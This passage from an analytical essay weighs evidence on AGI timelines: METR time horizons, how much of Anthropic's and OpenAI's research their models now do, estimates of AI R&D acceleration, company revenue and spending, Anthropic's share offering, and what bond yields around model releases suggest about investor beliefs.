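Here a and b are numbers fitted separately for each model, and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is 0.5 when a = b·log₂ t, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also explains, the fit uses the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. A model with a = 9 and b = 1 would have a horizon of 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours). It would succeed at about 73 per cent of tasks half that long and 27 per cent of tasks twice that long.

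A 50 per cent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
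| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), an update that added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. In March METR corrected a statistical error, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The last two figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the automation of AI research.

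Estimates of the doubling time depend on where the trend starts. METR's original paper put it at about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Anthropic's essay uses a figure of roughly four months, but it also gives a rise from four minutes to 12 hours in two years. That 180-fold increase is about seven and a half doublings, or one every 3.2 months.

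To see how much the choice matters, suppose the trend continues from 12 hours in February 2026, with a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches a month of work | Horizon reaches a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Four months | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| Seven months | Spring 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Even at the slowest estimated rate, models would have a 50% chance of completing year-long software projects by 2030, so people who accept the trend don't worry much about which estimate is right. Anthropic's extrapolation is more cautious. It says that if the trend holds, models could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks.

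METR can no longer follow the trend with its present tasks, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50 per cent, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model often fails, and it now has too few of these for the best models. A handful of results can therefore move the estimate by many hours. The choice of tasks also affects shorter estimates. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks and three hours and 34 minutes on the newer one, an increase of more than half with no change in the model.

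The 89-day doubling time may also have been temporary. From 2024, laboratories rapidly increased the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A laboratory can go from a very small share to a large one only once. After that, the computing power it uses for reinforcement learning can grow no faster than its total computing budget, and the doubling time may move back towards the older figure.

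METR adds that its tasks are more clearly defined than most paid work, with full instructions and a score that software can calculate. A two-hour task is thus closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. Horizons in other fields have grown at similar rates but from different levels, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A long horizon in software is therefore poor evidence that a model already has general intelligence, but better evidence for the next step of the argument, since much of AI research is software work.

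### The share of AI research that models do

Outsiders see little of how laboratories use their own models. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as patchy and dependent on what companies choose to release. Some participants in the debate take the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is near, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published much more about how they use their models.

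Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the company's R&D Automation Index as a way to show the public how far AI is building the next version of itself. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index applies a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI to different kinds of research work. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises.

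Claude did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any time.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the same kind of system did the work and judged how much of it needed a person. Even if the ratings are right, the index measures who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but staff have to check every result carefully, the time saved could be small.

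OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It supports the claim with records of how its staff use coding agents. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

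These figures measure the time and money that go into agents, which may run for hours and produce nothing useful. OpenAI also looked at results, using an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. However, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed a human to intervene at least once, and OpenAI left out cases where the classifier was uncertain. Agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they had much more computing power.

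In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer and investor Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks less favourably, as flat. A rising success rate on the tasks staff request is consistent with flat results, because people learn which jobs to give an agent. A fixed set of research tasks would test the models better, although it would miss gains from staff using them well.

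Anthropic's figures for code raise a similar problem. The company reported in its June essay that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May, and it has also reported a roughly eightfold rise in code output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that eight times the code need not mean eight times the research, because when code becomes easier to produce, people write more of it for tasks they would once have thought not worth the effort, such as testing minor ideas. Kwa says this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

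### Whether Anthropic's research has become faster

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". For several weeks this was a good reply to anyone who thought that self-improvement was already under way, because the company with perhaps the most evidence to offer had looked for a doubling of its pace and had not found one.

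*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

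METR published its own findings on the same day, 5 November, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). During the 11-week investigation, Anthropic gave METR staff access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews. The blogger thezvi reproduces the main conclusions in a commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

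This estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. Scores on the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

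Anthropic's August statement was about the effect of AI on research, while METR's conclusion was about the pace of progress from all causes, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for more than half of the extra 0.9. Without AI, the pace would be between 1 and 1.45, which means AI would be multiplying it by between 1.3 and 1.9, and "not yet by a factor of 2" could still be true.

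The evidence for acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. According to thezvi, Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate of progress, but the newer internal models rule that out. Epoch AI's index of released models from all companies has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Investors and academics who rely on public data therefore have good reason to see fast but steady progress, while laboratory staff see an acceleration. This may explain part of the gap between their forecasts.

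Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In his reply, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Anthropic's version of the index is another weakness in the evidence, because a company may improve faster on the tests it watches most closely.

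Staff estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that a few months earlier. The figures come from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had already found a staff survey to be weak evidence when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May. It cited the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and people's difficulty in judging their own speed-up accurately.

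Exaggeration isn't the only way to reconcile 12 with two. Suppose AI makes a share s of the research process 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone. The overall speed-up is:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

This equals two when s is about 0.55. Staff could be right about 55 per cent of the process and the company would still move only twice as fast, because the other 45 per cent (deciding what to try, waiting for experiments, checking code) would take as long as before. If AI then did its 55 per cent instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only to 2.2, so large further gains would have to come from speeding up the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

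### Faster research and the remaining distance to AGI

Someone who thinks AGI is far away would not expect it within a few years just because research became twice as fast. The researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2042, about 16 years from now. If the whole field moved twice as fast from today, and the respondents had not already allowed for this, the date would become 2034. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 or 2029 must believe either that much less research remains or that the pace will keep rising.

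The feedback-loop argument is a reason to expect it to keep rising. Better models speed up research, which produces still better models, which speed it up again. But research can also get harder as people make the easier discoveries. Imagine progress as a series of equal steps in capability. After each step, AI multiplies the speed of research by p, while the next step takes d times as much work. If the current step takes T months, the step n steps later will take:

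T × (d/p)ⁿ

When p is greater than d, each step takes less time than the last. With T = 12, p = 2 and d = 1.5, the steps take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, so in theory an unlimited number of them fit into four years. In practice some limit, such as the supply of chips, would stop this well before then. With p = 1.3 and the same d, the steps take 12, 13.8 and 16 months, so progress slows down even though AI makes research 30 per cent faster at every step. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore doesn't settle whether the loop sustains itself, because that also depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

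METR's investigation offers some support for the advocates' case. As quoted by thezvi, METR saw no sign of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and no strong diminishing returns. It concluded that there was a significant risk of faster acceleration. But it warned that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information, and that it might have missed important ones. AI was mainly assisting human researchers, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

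thezvi thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI trends, extended Anthropic's automation figures and got a slightly later result, in which Claude leads most of the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. Both forecasts depend on a short run of data. Todd's is a projection from an index that was below 1 per cent in February, and work that is hard to automate will make up a growing share of what is left. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration of this kind.

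Anthropic treats the outcome as open and describes three possible futures in its June essay, which The Decoder summarises. Progress might level off, perhaps because of shortages of energy or chips, although Anthropic thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. AI might keep making research more efficient while people choose its direction, so that a company of 100 could do the work of 10,000 or more. Or AI might take over the whole process. Anthropic places itself in the second future for now. It notes that models have become very good at carrying out instructions but still lag behind people in judgement. For example, Anthropic reports that success on a benchmark in which a model reruns a published paper's code and data to confirm its results rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later, but this benchmark does not test whether a model can choose which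 paper is worth writing.

Several people who make this case also want AI development to slow down. In September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Their forecasts are best read as assuming no such slowdown, so an agreed pause could delay AGI beyond the dates they predicted without showing that they had misjudged the technology.

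A partial pause might change less than its supporters hope. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August because of possible cyber risks, the computing power used for experiments on them fell by 59.2 per cent within a week. OpenAI calculates that researchers made up for about 85 per cent of the fall with extra work on other models.

### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful check on benchmarks and staff surveys, which come from people with views about AI, because customers could spend the money on something else. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold when he wrote. He points out that revenue also pays for more computing power, which helps produce the next models.

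OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, which cited the company's finance chief. Axios, citing anonymous sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported in August that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. None of these figures is a year's actual sales. A company that signs many customers in one month will have a high run rate even if some leave the next.

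The faster growth of OpenAI and Anthropic's joint revenue doesn't mean that either company is growing faster than before, because the total speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at about ten times. If Anthropic starts a year with 20 per cent of the joint revenue, and OpenAI grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 4.8-fold (0.8 × 3.5 + 0.2 × 10). If Anthropic starts with half, the total grows 6.75-fold.

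Todd therefore asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year. Two more years of such growth from $65 billion in July 2026 would bring its revenue to $6.5 trillion, more than Germany's annual output. Only a model that did a large share of the world's paid work could plausibly earn that much. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 can accept the projection, but the growth so far isn't enough reason to accept it, since a young company with a popular product can grow tenfold several times before it runs out of customers.

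Revenue would be stronger evidence that general intelligence is near if it showed companies paying for models to do whole jobs without supervision. The published totals don't separate this spending from subscriptions to a coding assistant.

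## Investing in AI without expecting general intelligence

An investor can put a large sum into AI and still think AGI is probably decades away. If the payoff from AGI is big enough, a small chance of it justifies the investment. An investor may also expect AI companies to earn good profits from useful software even without AGI.

### The probability that justifies a bet

Ana and Ben's bet, in the earlier example, paid 20 times the stake if AGI arrived in time and nothing otherwise. A disappointing AI company usually leaves something behind, such as chips, customers or a product that works. Suppose, then, that a stake returns 20 times its cost if AGI arrives and half its cost if it doesn't. If p is the probability of AGI, the expected return on each dollar is:

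20p + 0.5(1 − p)

The bet breaks even when the probability p that AGI arrives in time is 0.5/19.5, or about 2.6 per cent. Someone who is 97 per cent sure that AGI will not arrive in time would still have a positive expected return.

If a stake returns H times its cost with AGI and L times its cost without it, the break-even probability of AGI is (1 − L)/(H − L). When H is 20, this probability depends heavily on L.

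| Return without AGI | Break-even probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Half the stake | 2.6% |
| Nine tenths of the stake | 0.5% |
| The whole stake or more | 0% |

These figures don't account for the time the money is tied up. If an investor could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere, a dollar has to become $1.61 after five years, and the break-even probability in the half-stake case rises from 2.6 to 5.7 per cent. The break-even probability also rises if some kinds of AGI would make money useless, because everyone was dead or had all they wanted. If half the cases in which AGI arrives were like this, it would be 5.3 per cent, without adjusting for the 10 per cent annual return.

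How much of their wealth people invest is better evidence of their beliefs than whether they invest. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for maximizing the long-run growth of wealth, an investor who gave AGI a 5 per cent chance would put 5 per cent of her wealth into the half-stake bet. At a 50 per cent chance, she would put in about 97 per cent. This evidence can still be misleading, since a specialist AI fund holds only AI shares because its clients hired it to do so.

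### Ordinary profits and capital expenditure

The investor in the last row of the table does not need to believe in AGI, because the ordinary business repays the investment. Whether AI companies can repay investors this way depends on how much they spend. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that, after first-quarter earnings, the four companies planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips), 77 per cent more than in 2025. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, have since raised their plans.

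The revenue needed to pay for an outlay K depends on how long the equipment lasts (n years), the yearly return that the owner requires (k), and the share of revenue left after electricity, staff and other running costs (m):

Revenue per year = (K/m) × k / (1 − (1 + k)⁻ⁿ)

If, for example, investors require a 10 per cent return, the equipment lasts six years and 60 per cent of revenue is left after running costs, the $725 billion would require about $280 billion of revenue a year for six years. If the equipment lasted only four years, it would require about $380 billion a year. If the companies spent $725 billion every year and the equipment lasted six years, they would eventually be recovering six years' spending at the same time, which would require about $1.7 trillion of revenue a year.

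OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of about $135 billion in late summer 2026. The four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services, so AI laboratories don't have to supply all of the revenue. Existing kinds of product could plausibly earn back one year's spending. To earn back several more years at this level, AI would have to become one of the world's largest industries, but it could do so by selling tools that fall well short of AGI. The fund managers who told Bank of America that companies were overinvesting may simply doubt that sales will grow enough.

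Customers also have to benefit eventually, or they will stop paying. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, says AI has produced "zero financial payoff" for American companies outside technology. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes him in a commentary on Anthropic's share offering. Companies often buy a new technology before it raises their profits, so they may keep spending for a few years without a payoff, but the lack of one makes the larger revenue figures harder to believe.

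Anthropic's accounts show the same problem. On 26 October 2026 it published an S-1, the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the American public. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives figures from an amended version. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, 47 per cent more than in the second. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its net loss was $23.29 billion, mainly because of a non-cash charge on notes that convert into shares.

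Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, slightly more than the $67.8 billion that four quarters like the third would bring in, though Anthropic also has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes the main commercial danger. Most customers pay by usage, while many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default.

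The required growth is large but does not depend on AGI. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over eight years and spent 60 per cent of its revenue on computing, it would need average revenue of about $187 billion a year, a little under three times its third-quarter pace. That is much less growth than the tenfold increase every year that Todd considered.

Some of Anthropic's backers also sell to it. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the public offering. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. These suppliers could lose money on their shares and still gain from Anthropic's orders.

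### What share prices reveal

Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, might look like a sign that investors expect AGI. The company sold its shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the shares opened at $111.50 and briefly took the company's value above $2 trillion. At that price, investors were paying almost 30 times annualized third-quarter revenue.

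A company's price depends on both how likely investors think AGI is and what they think the business is worth without it, so neither can be worked out from the price alone. Suppose that Anthropic would be worth $10 trillion if AGI arrived. If investors think it would otherwise be worth $1.5 trillion, a price of $2 trillion implies a 6 per cent chance of AGI. If they think it would otherwise be worth $0.5 trillion, the same price implies a 16 per cent chance. If they think the ordinary business is worth the full $2 trillion, the price includes nothing for AGI. The $10 trillion is also a guess, and a lower figure would raise the first two probabilities.

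Analysts disagree widely even about the ordinary value. The Tech Portal reports a fair-value estimate of $92 a share from the research firm Morningstar and a two-year price target of $155 from Melius Research. The two firms are estimating different things, but neither needs a view on AGI to make its estimate.

Anthropic's lenders, like other bondholders, would gain nothing extra from AGI. thezvi reports that its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and that its junior debt appears to yield about 8.5 per cent. A lender who reinvests the interest at that rate turns $1 into about $1.50 in five years. thezvi thinks the yield is fair but the shares are a far better purchase, because shareholders might gain many times as much as lenders if Anthropic prospers and would fare the same as them if AI kills everyone.

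### Growth, extinction and interest rates

Government bonds avoid some of these difficulties, because their payments don't depend on which AI company wins. Economists expect bond yields to respond to beliefs about growth and survival, because those beliefs affect how much people save. People have less reason to save for ten years from now if they expect to be much richer by then, and even less if they expect to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers must offer a higher real interest rate (the return after inflation) to attract savings.

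The standard derivation starts with a household deciding whether to lend one more dollar for a year. It uses five quantities, all of them yearly rates except θ:

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount wellbeing merely because it comes later.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much when θ is 1 and a quarter as much when θ is 2.
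- δ (delta) is the risk of extinction.

If the household consumes C₀ this year, an extra dollar now is worth C₀^−θ to it. If it lends the dollar, it gets back e^r dollars next year, when its consumption is C₁. Each of those is worth C₁^−θ, reduced by impatience and by the chance that nobody is alive to spend it. The household is content with its saving when the two sides are equal:

C₀^−θ = e^(r − ρ − δ) × C₁^−θ

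Since C₁ = C₀e^g, taking logarithms of both sides gives:

r = ρ + θg + δ

With impatience at 1 per cent and no risk of extinction, the formula gives these rates:

| Growth | Real interest rate if θ = 1 | Real interest rate if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 21% |

A 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction would add one percentage point to each rate.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish apply this link in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which they first posted in January 2023 and revised in June 2026. Transformative AI would either make people much richer or put their lives at risk. Either prospect should raise real interest rates, so investors who expected transformative AI soon would push long-term rates up. Long-term real rates were low in 2023, and the economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI in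 the coming decades.

Chow and his colleagues drew part of their evidence from a comparison across countries. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that they found higher medium-term real rates where people expected faster growth and where growth later turned out to be faster. Earlier researchers, who mostly used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, had found a weak or even negative relationship. The theory therefore has some support, but not enough to estimate the date of AGI from an interest rate.

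Uncertainty can also keep interest rates low even when investors expect fast growth. People who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor save more as a precaution, which lowers the real rate. If consumption growth is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula subtracts a further ½θ²σ². With θ at 2, raising σ from 2 to 10 percentage points lowers the real rate by about 1.9 points, which offsets the effect of almost one extra point of expected growth.

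A small chance of AGI would barely affect interest rates. Suppose θ is 1, growth stays at 2 per cent for ten years, and AGI then either raises it to 10 per cent for the next ten or never arrives. If investors were certain of AGI, the real yield on a 20-year bond would be 7 per cent instead of 3. If they gave it a 20 per cent chance, the yield would be about 3.6 per cent, and at a 2.6 per cent chance it would be less than 3.1. Investors could therefore think AGI likely enough to justify the half-stake bet while barely changing bond yields.

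### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields may be easier to interpret than their level, because fewer other things change in a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi, in the July 2026 version of their paper, studied American government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. Yields on some long-term bonds fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls seem to have begun 10 to 15 trading days before the releases, which is plausible because laboratories often let outsiders test a model early.

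Many things move bond prices, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether 30 random dates would often give similar results. They drew 5,000 sets of false release dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and compared the falls around the real dates with those around the false ones. Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, falls this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.039 after correcting for the number of bonds tested). Over 30 days on either side, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.132). A second test, which kept the release dates and shifted the bond data in time, gave p-values of 0.080 for the shorter window and 0.150 for the longer one. This test requires several months of data after each release, so it left out releases after early July 2025.

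The pattern is clearer when the releases are divided into good and bad news about the pace of progress. Andrews and Farboodi checked whether forecasters' median date on Metaculus's harder question, about the first general AI system, became earlier or later around each release. It became earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 (p = 0.007 in the shorter window and 0.040 in the longer one). At least in the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when forecasters brought their dates forward by more.

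With so few events, one coincidence could have a large effect on the result. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a bank failure can lower bond yields on its own. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three dates in turn. Yields still fell around good-news releases, although leaving out some pairs and trios made the result statistically insignificant. The researchers found no comparable response in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares, apart from brief movements early in the window.

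Share prices might not rise even if investors expected faster growth, because faster growth raises future dividends but, according to the formula, also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If a company's dividends grow at the same rate g as the economy, and investors discount them at r, its shares are worth 1/(r − g) times next year's dividend. With impatience at 1 per cent and θ at 2, that is 33 times the dividend when growth is 2 per cent and 9 times when growth is 10 per cent. News of faster growth could therefore lower share prices in general, even if a few AI companies did very well.

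### Why yields might fall on good news

A fall in yields is hard to reconcile with the simple formula, r = ρ + θg + δ. Good news about AI should mean faster growth (g), a greater risk of extinction, or both, and each should raise yields. If yields fall, one of the terms on the right-hand side must have fallen. Impatience (ρ) has no obvious reason to change when a laboratory releases a model, which leaves lower expected growth or a lower risk of extreme outcomes (δ). Those outcomes include both extinction and a world of such plenty that money no longer matters.

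Andrews and Farboodi calculated how large these changes in belief would have to be. With θ at 2, the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. They found that changes in uncertainty played little part. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, expected growth would have fallen by almost 1.5 points. Normal growth is around 2 per cent, so it is hard to believe that three years of AI progress lowered investors' expectations by that much.

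Extreme outcomes also cannot be the whole explanation. If humanity went extinct, ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would be equally worthless, so a change in that risk should move both prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, long-dated ordinary bonds rose more than inflation-protected ones, perhaps because investors also lowered their long-run forecasts of inflation.

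Several economists have proposed ways for yields to fall while expected growth rises. Caleb Maresca, in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), drops the assumption that everyone shares in the growth. Suppose shareholders and workers each account for half of consumption. With AI, shareholders' consumption grows by 8 per cent a year and workers' does not grow at all, so total growth is 4 per cent instead of 2. If workers set the price of safe bonds, the formula applies to their growth rate, and with θ at 2 the real rate falls from 5 per cent to 1. This requires some barrier, such as a limit on borrowing. Without one, shareholders would borrow from workers at the low rate and push it back up.

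In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (2026), Ricardo Caballero argues that gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save a larger share of what they receive. Their extra savings push interest rates down, and low rates support high share prices and more investment in AI. Unlike Maresca's account, Caballero's doesn't require anybody to become poorer.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors Are Long in AI* (2026), Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the American government a safer borrower, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi's data give this argument little support. The price of insurance against an American government default hardly moved around the releases, apart from some movement before the good-news ones. If good news had made only government debt safer, the gap between corporate and government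 yields should have widened. It widened around the bad-news releases instead, but the gap is hard to interpret because AI news also affects the companies that issue corporate bonds.

Building on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's work, Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) that yields fell around releases of closed models, which customers can use only through the company that owns them, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This fits Maresca and Caballero's explanations fairly well, because closed models keep more of the gains with a few companies and their shareholders, while open ones spread them. It fits Kung and his colleagues' explanation less easily, because growth from either kind of model should help the government's finances.

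None of these accounts explains why yields fell on good news but did not rise on bad. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the bad news was not very bad. Metaculus also asks whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose even around the bad-news releases, by an average of 0.5 points, and by 1.3 points around the good-news ones. These averages come almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95 per cent.

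Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who used an economic model to argue that large technology companies' AI spending, combined with industry forecasts, implies that they expect high but very uncertain GDP growth. Anyone who distrusts those forecasts has reason to discount the result. High growth also would not necessarily mean AGI.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will have broad effects on the economy. That is a fair reading of the bond evidence, but taking this possibility seriously is far from forecasting AGI. The bond evidence also weakens the argument from low interest rates, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields don't show that investors expect little from AI.

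### Whether traders can profit from short timelines

A common objection to the argument from interest rates is that people who expect AGI soon have no good way to act on their belief. A trader who thinks real yields will rise as AGI approaches can borrow a 20-year bond, sell it, and plan to buy it back later at a lower price. If the bond makes a single payment of $100 at maturity and its yield rises from 2 to 5 per cent soon after the sale, its price falls from $67 to $38, and she makes a large profit.

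An investor who expects AGI soon could short bonds, but other investors may not change their minds until AGI arrives. Her profit would then come when she was dead, or so rich that she had little use for it. Until then she would have to pay the bonds' yield to their lender and cover any losses, on top of facing the usual limits on short selling. If enough people who expect AGI soon stayed out of the market for these reasons, interest rates would not reflect their beliefs.

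The usual reply is that she can profit before AGI arrives, once there is enough evidence to convince other investors that it is coming. If the most capable models began to do whole jobs in 2028, yields could rise years before anyone agreed that AGI existed.

An investor who expects to be rich or dead in ten years can act on that belief without betting against bonds. She can save less or borrow more, and spend the money now. With impatience at 1 per cent, θ at 1 and expected growth of 10 per cent, she should be willing to borrow at any real rate below 11 per cent. If the bank offers 3 per cent, she benefits as soon as she spends the loan, whatever other investors believe. If many people did the same, interest rates would rise, even if none of them intended that.

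The reply works best if many people hold the belief. A household can borrow only as much as its income and property support, and a few thousand laboratory employees who stopped saving would have no visible effect on the market for American government debt. Interest rates therefore reflect the beliefs of investors with a great deal of money, such as pension funds, banks and governments. Low rates are some evidence that these investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but very weak evidence about what a well-informed minority expects.

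Recent bond prices would not have encouraged the trader. A 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end rises in price by about 2 per cent when its yield falls by a tenth of a percentage point. If she had sold such a bond short before a typical release and its yield had then fallen that far, she would have lost about 2 per cent of the amount she sold, even if the release had strengthened her belief that AGI was close.

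### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic argues in a draft of its prospectus that AI could change the global economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. AI with that effect would easily qualify as transformative AI. thezvi, who read the published filing closely, thinks that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

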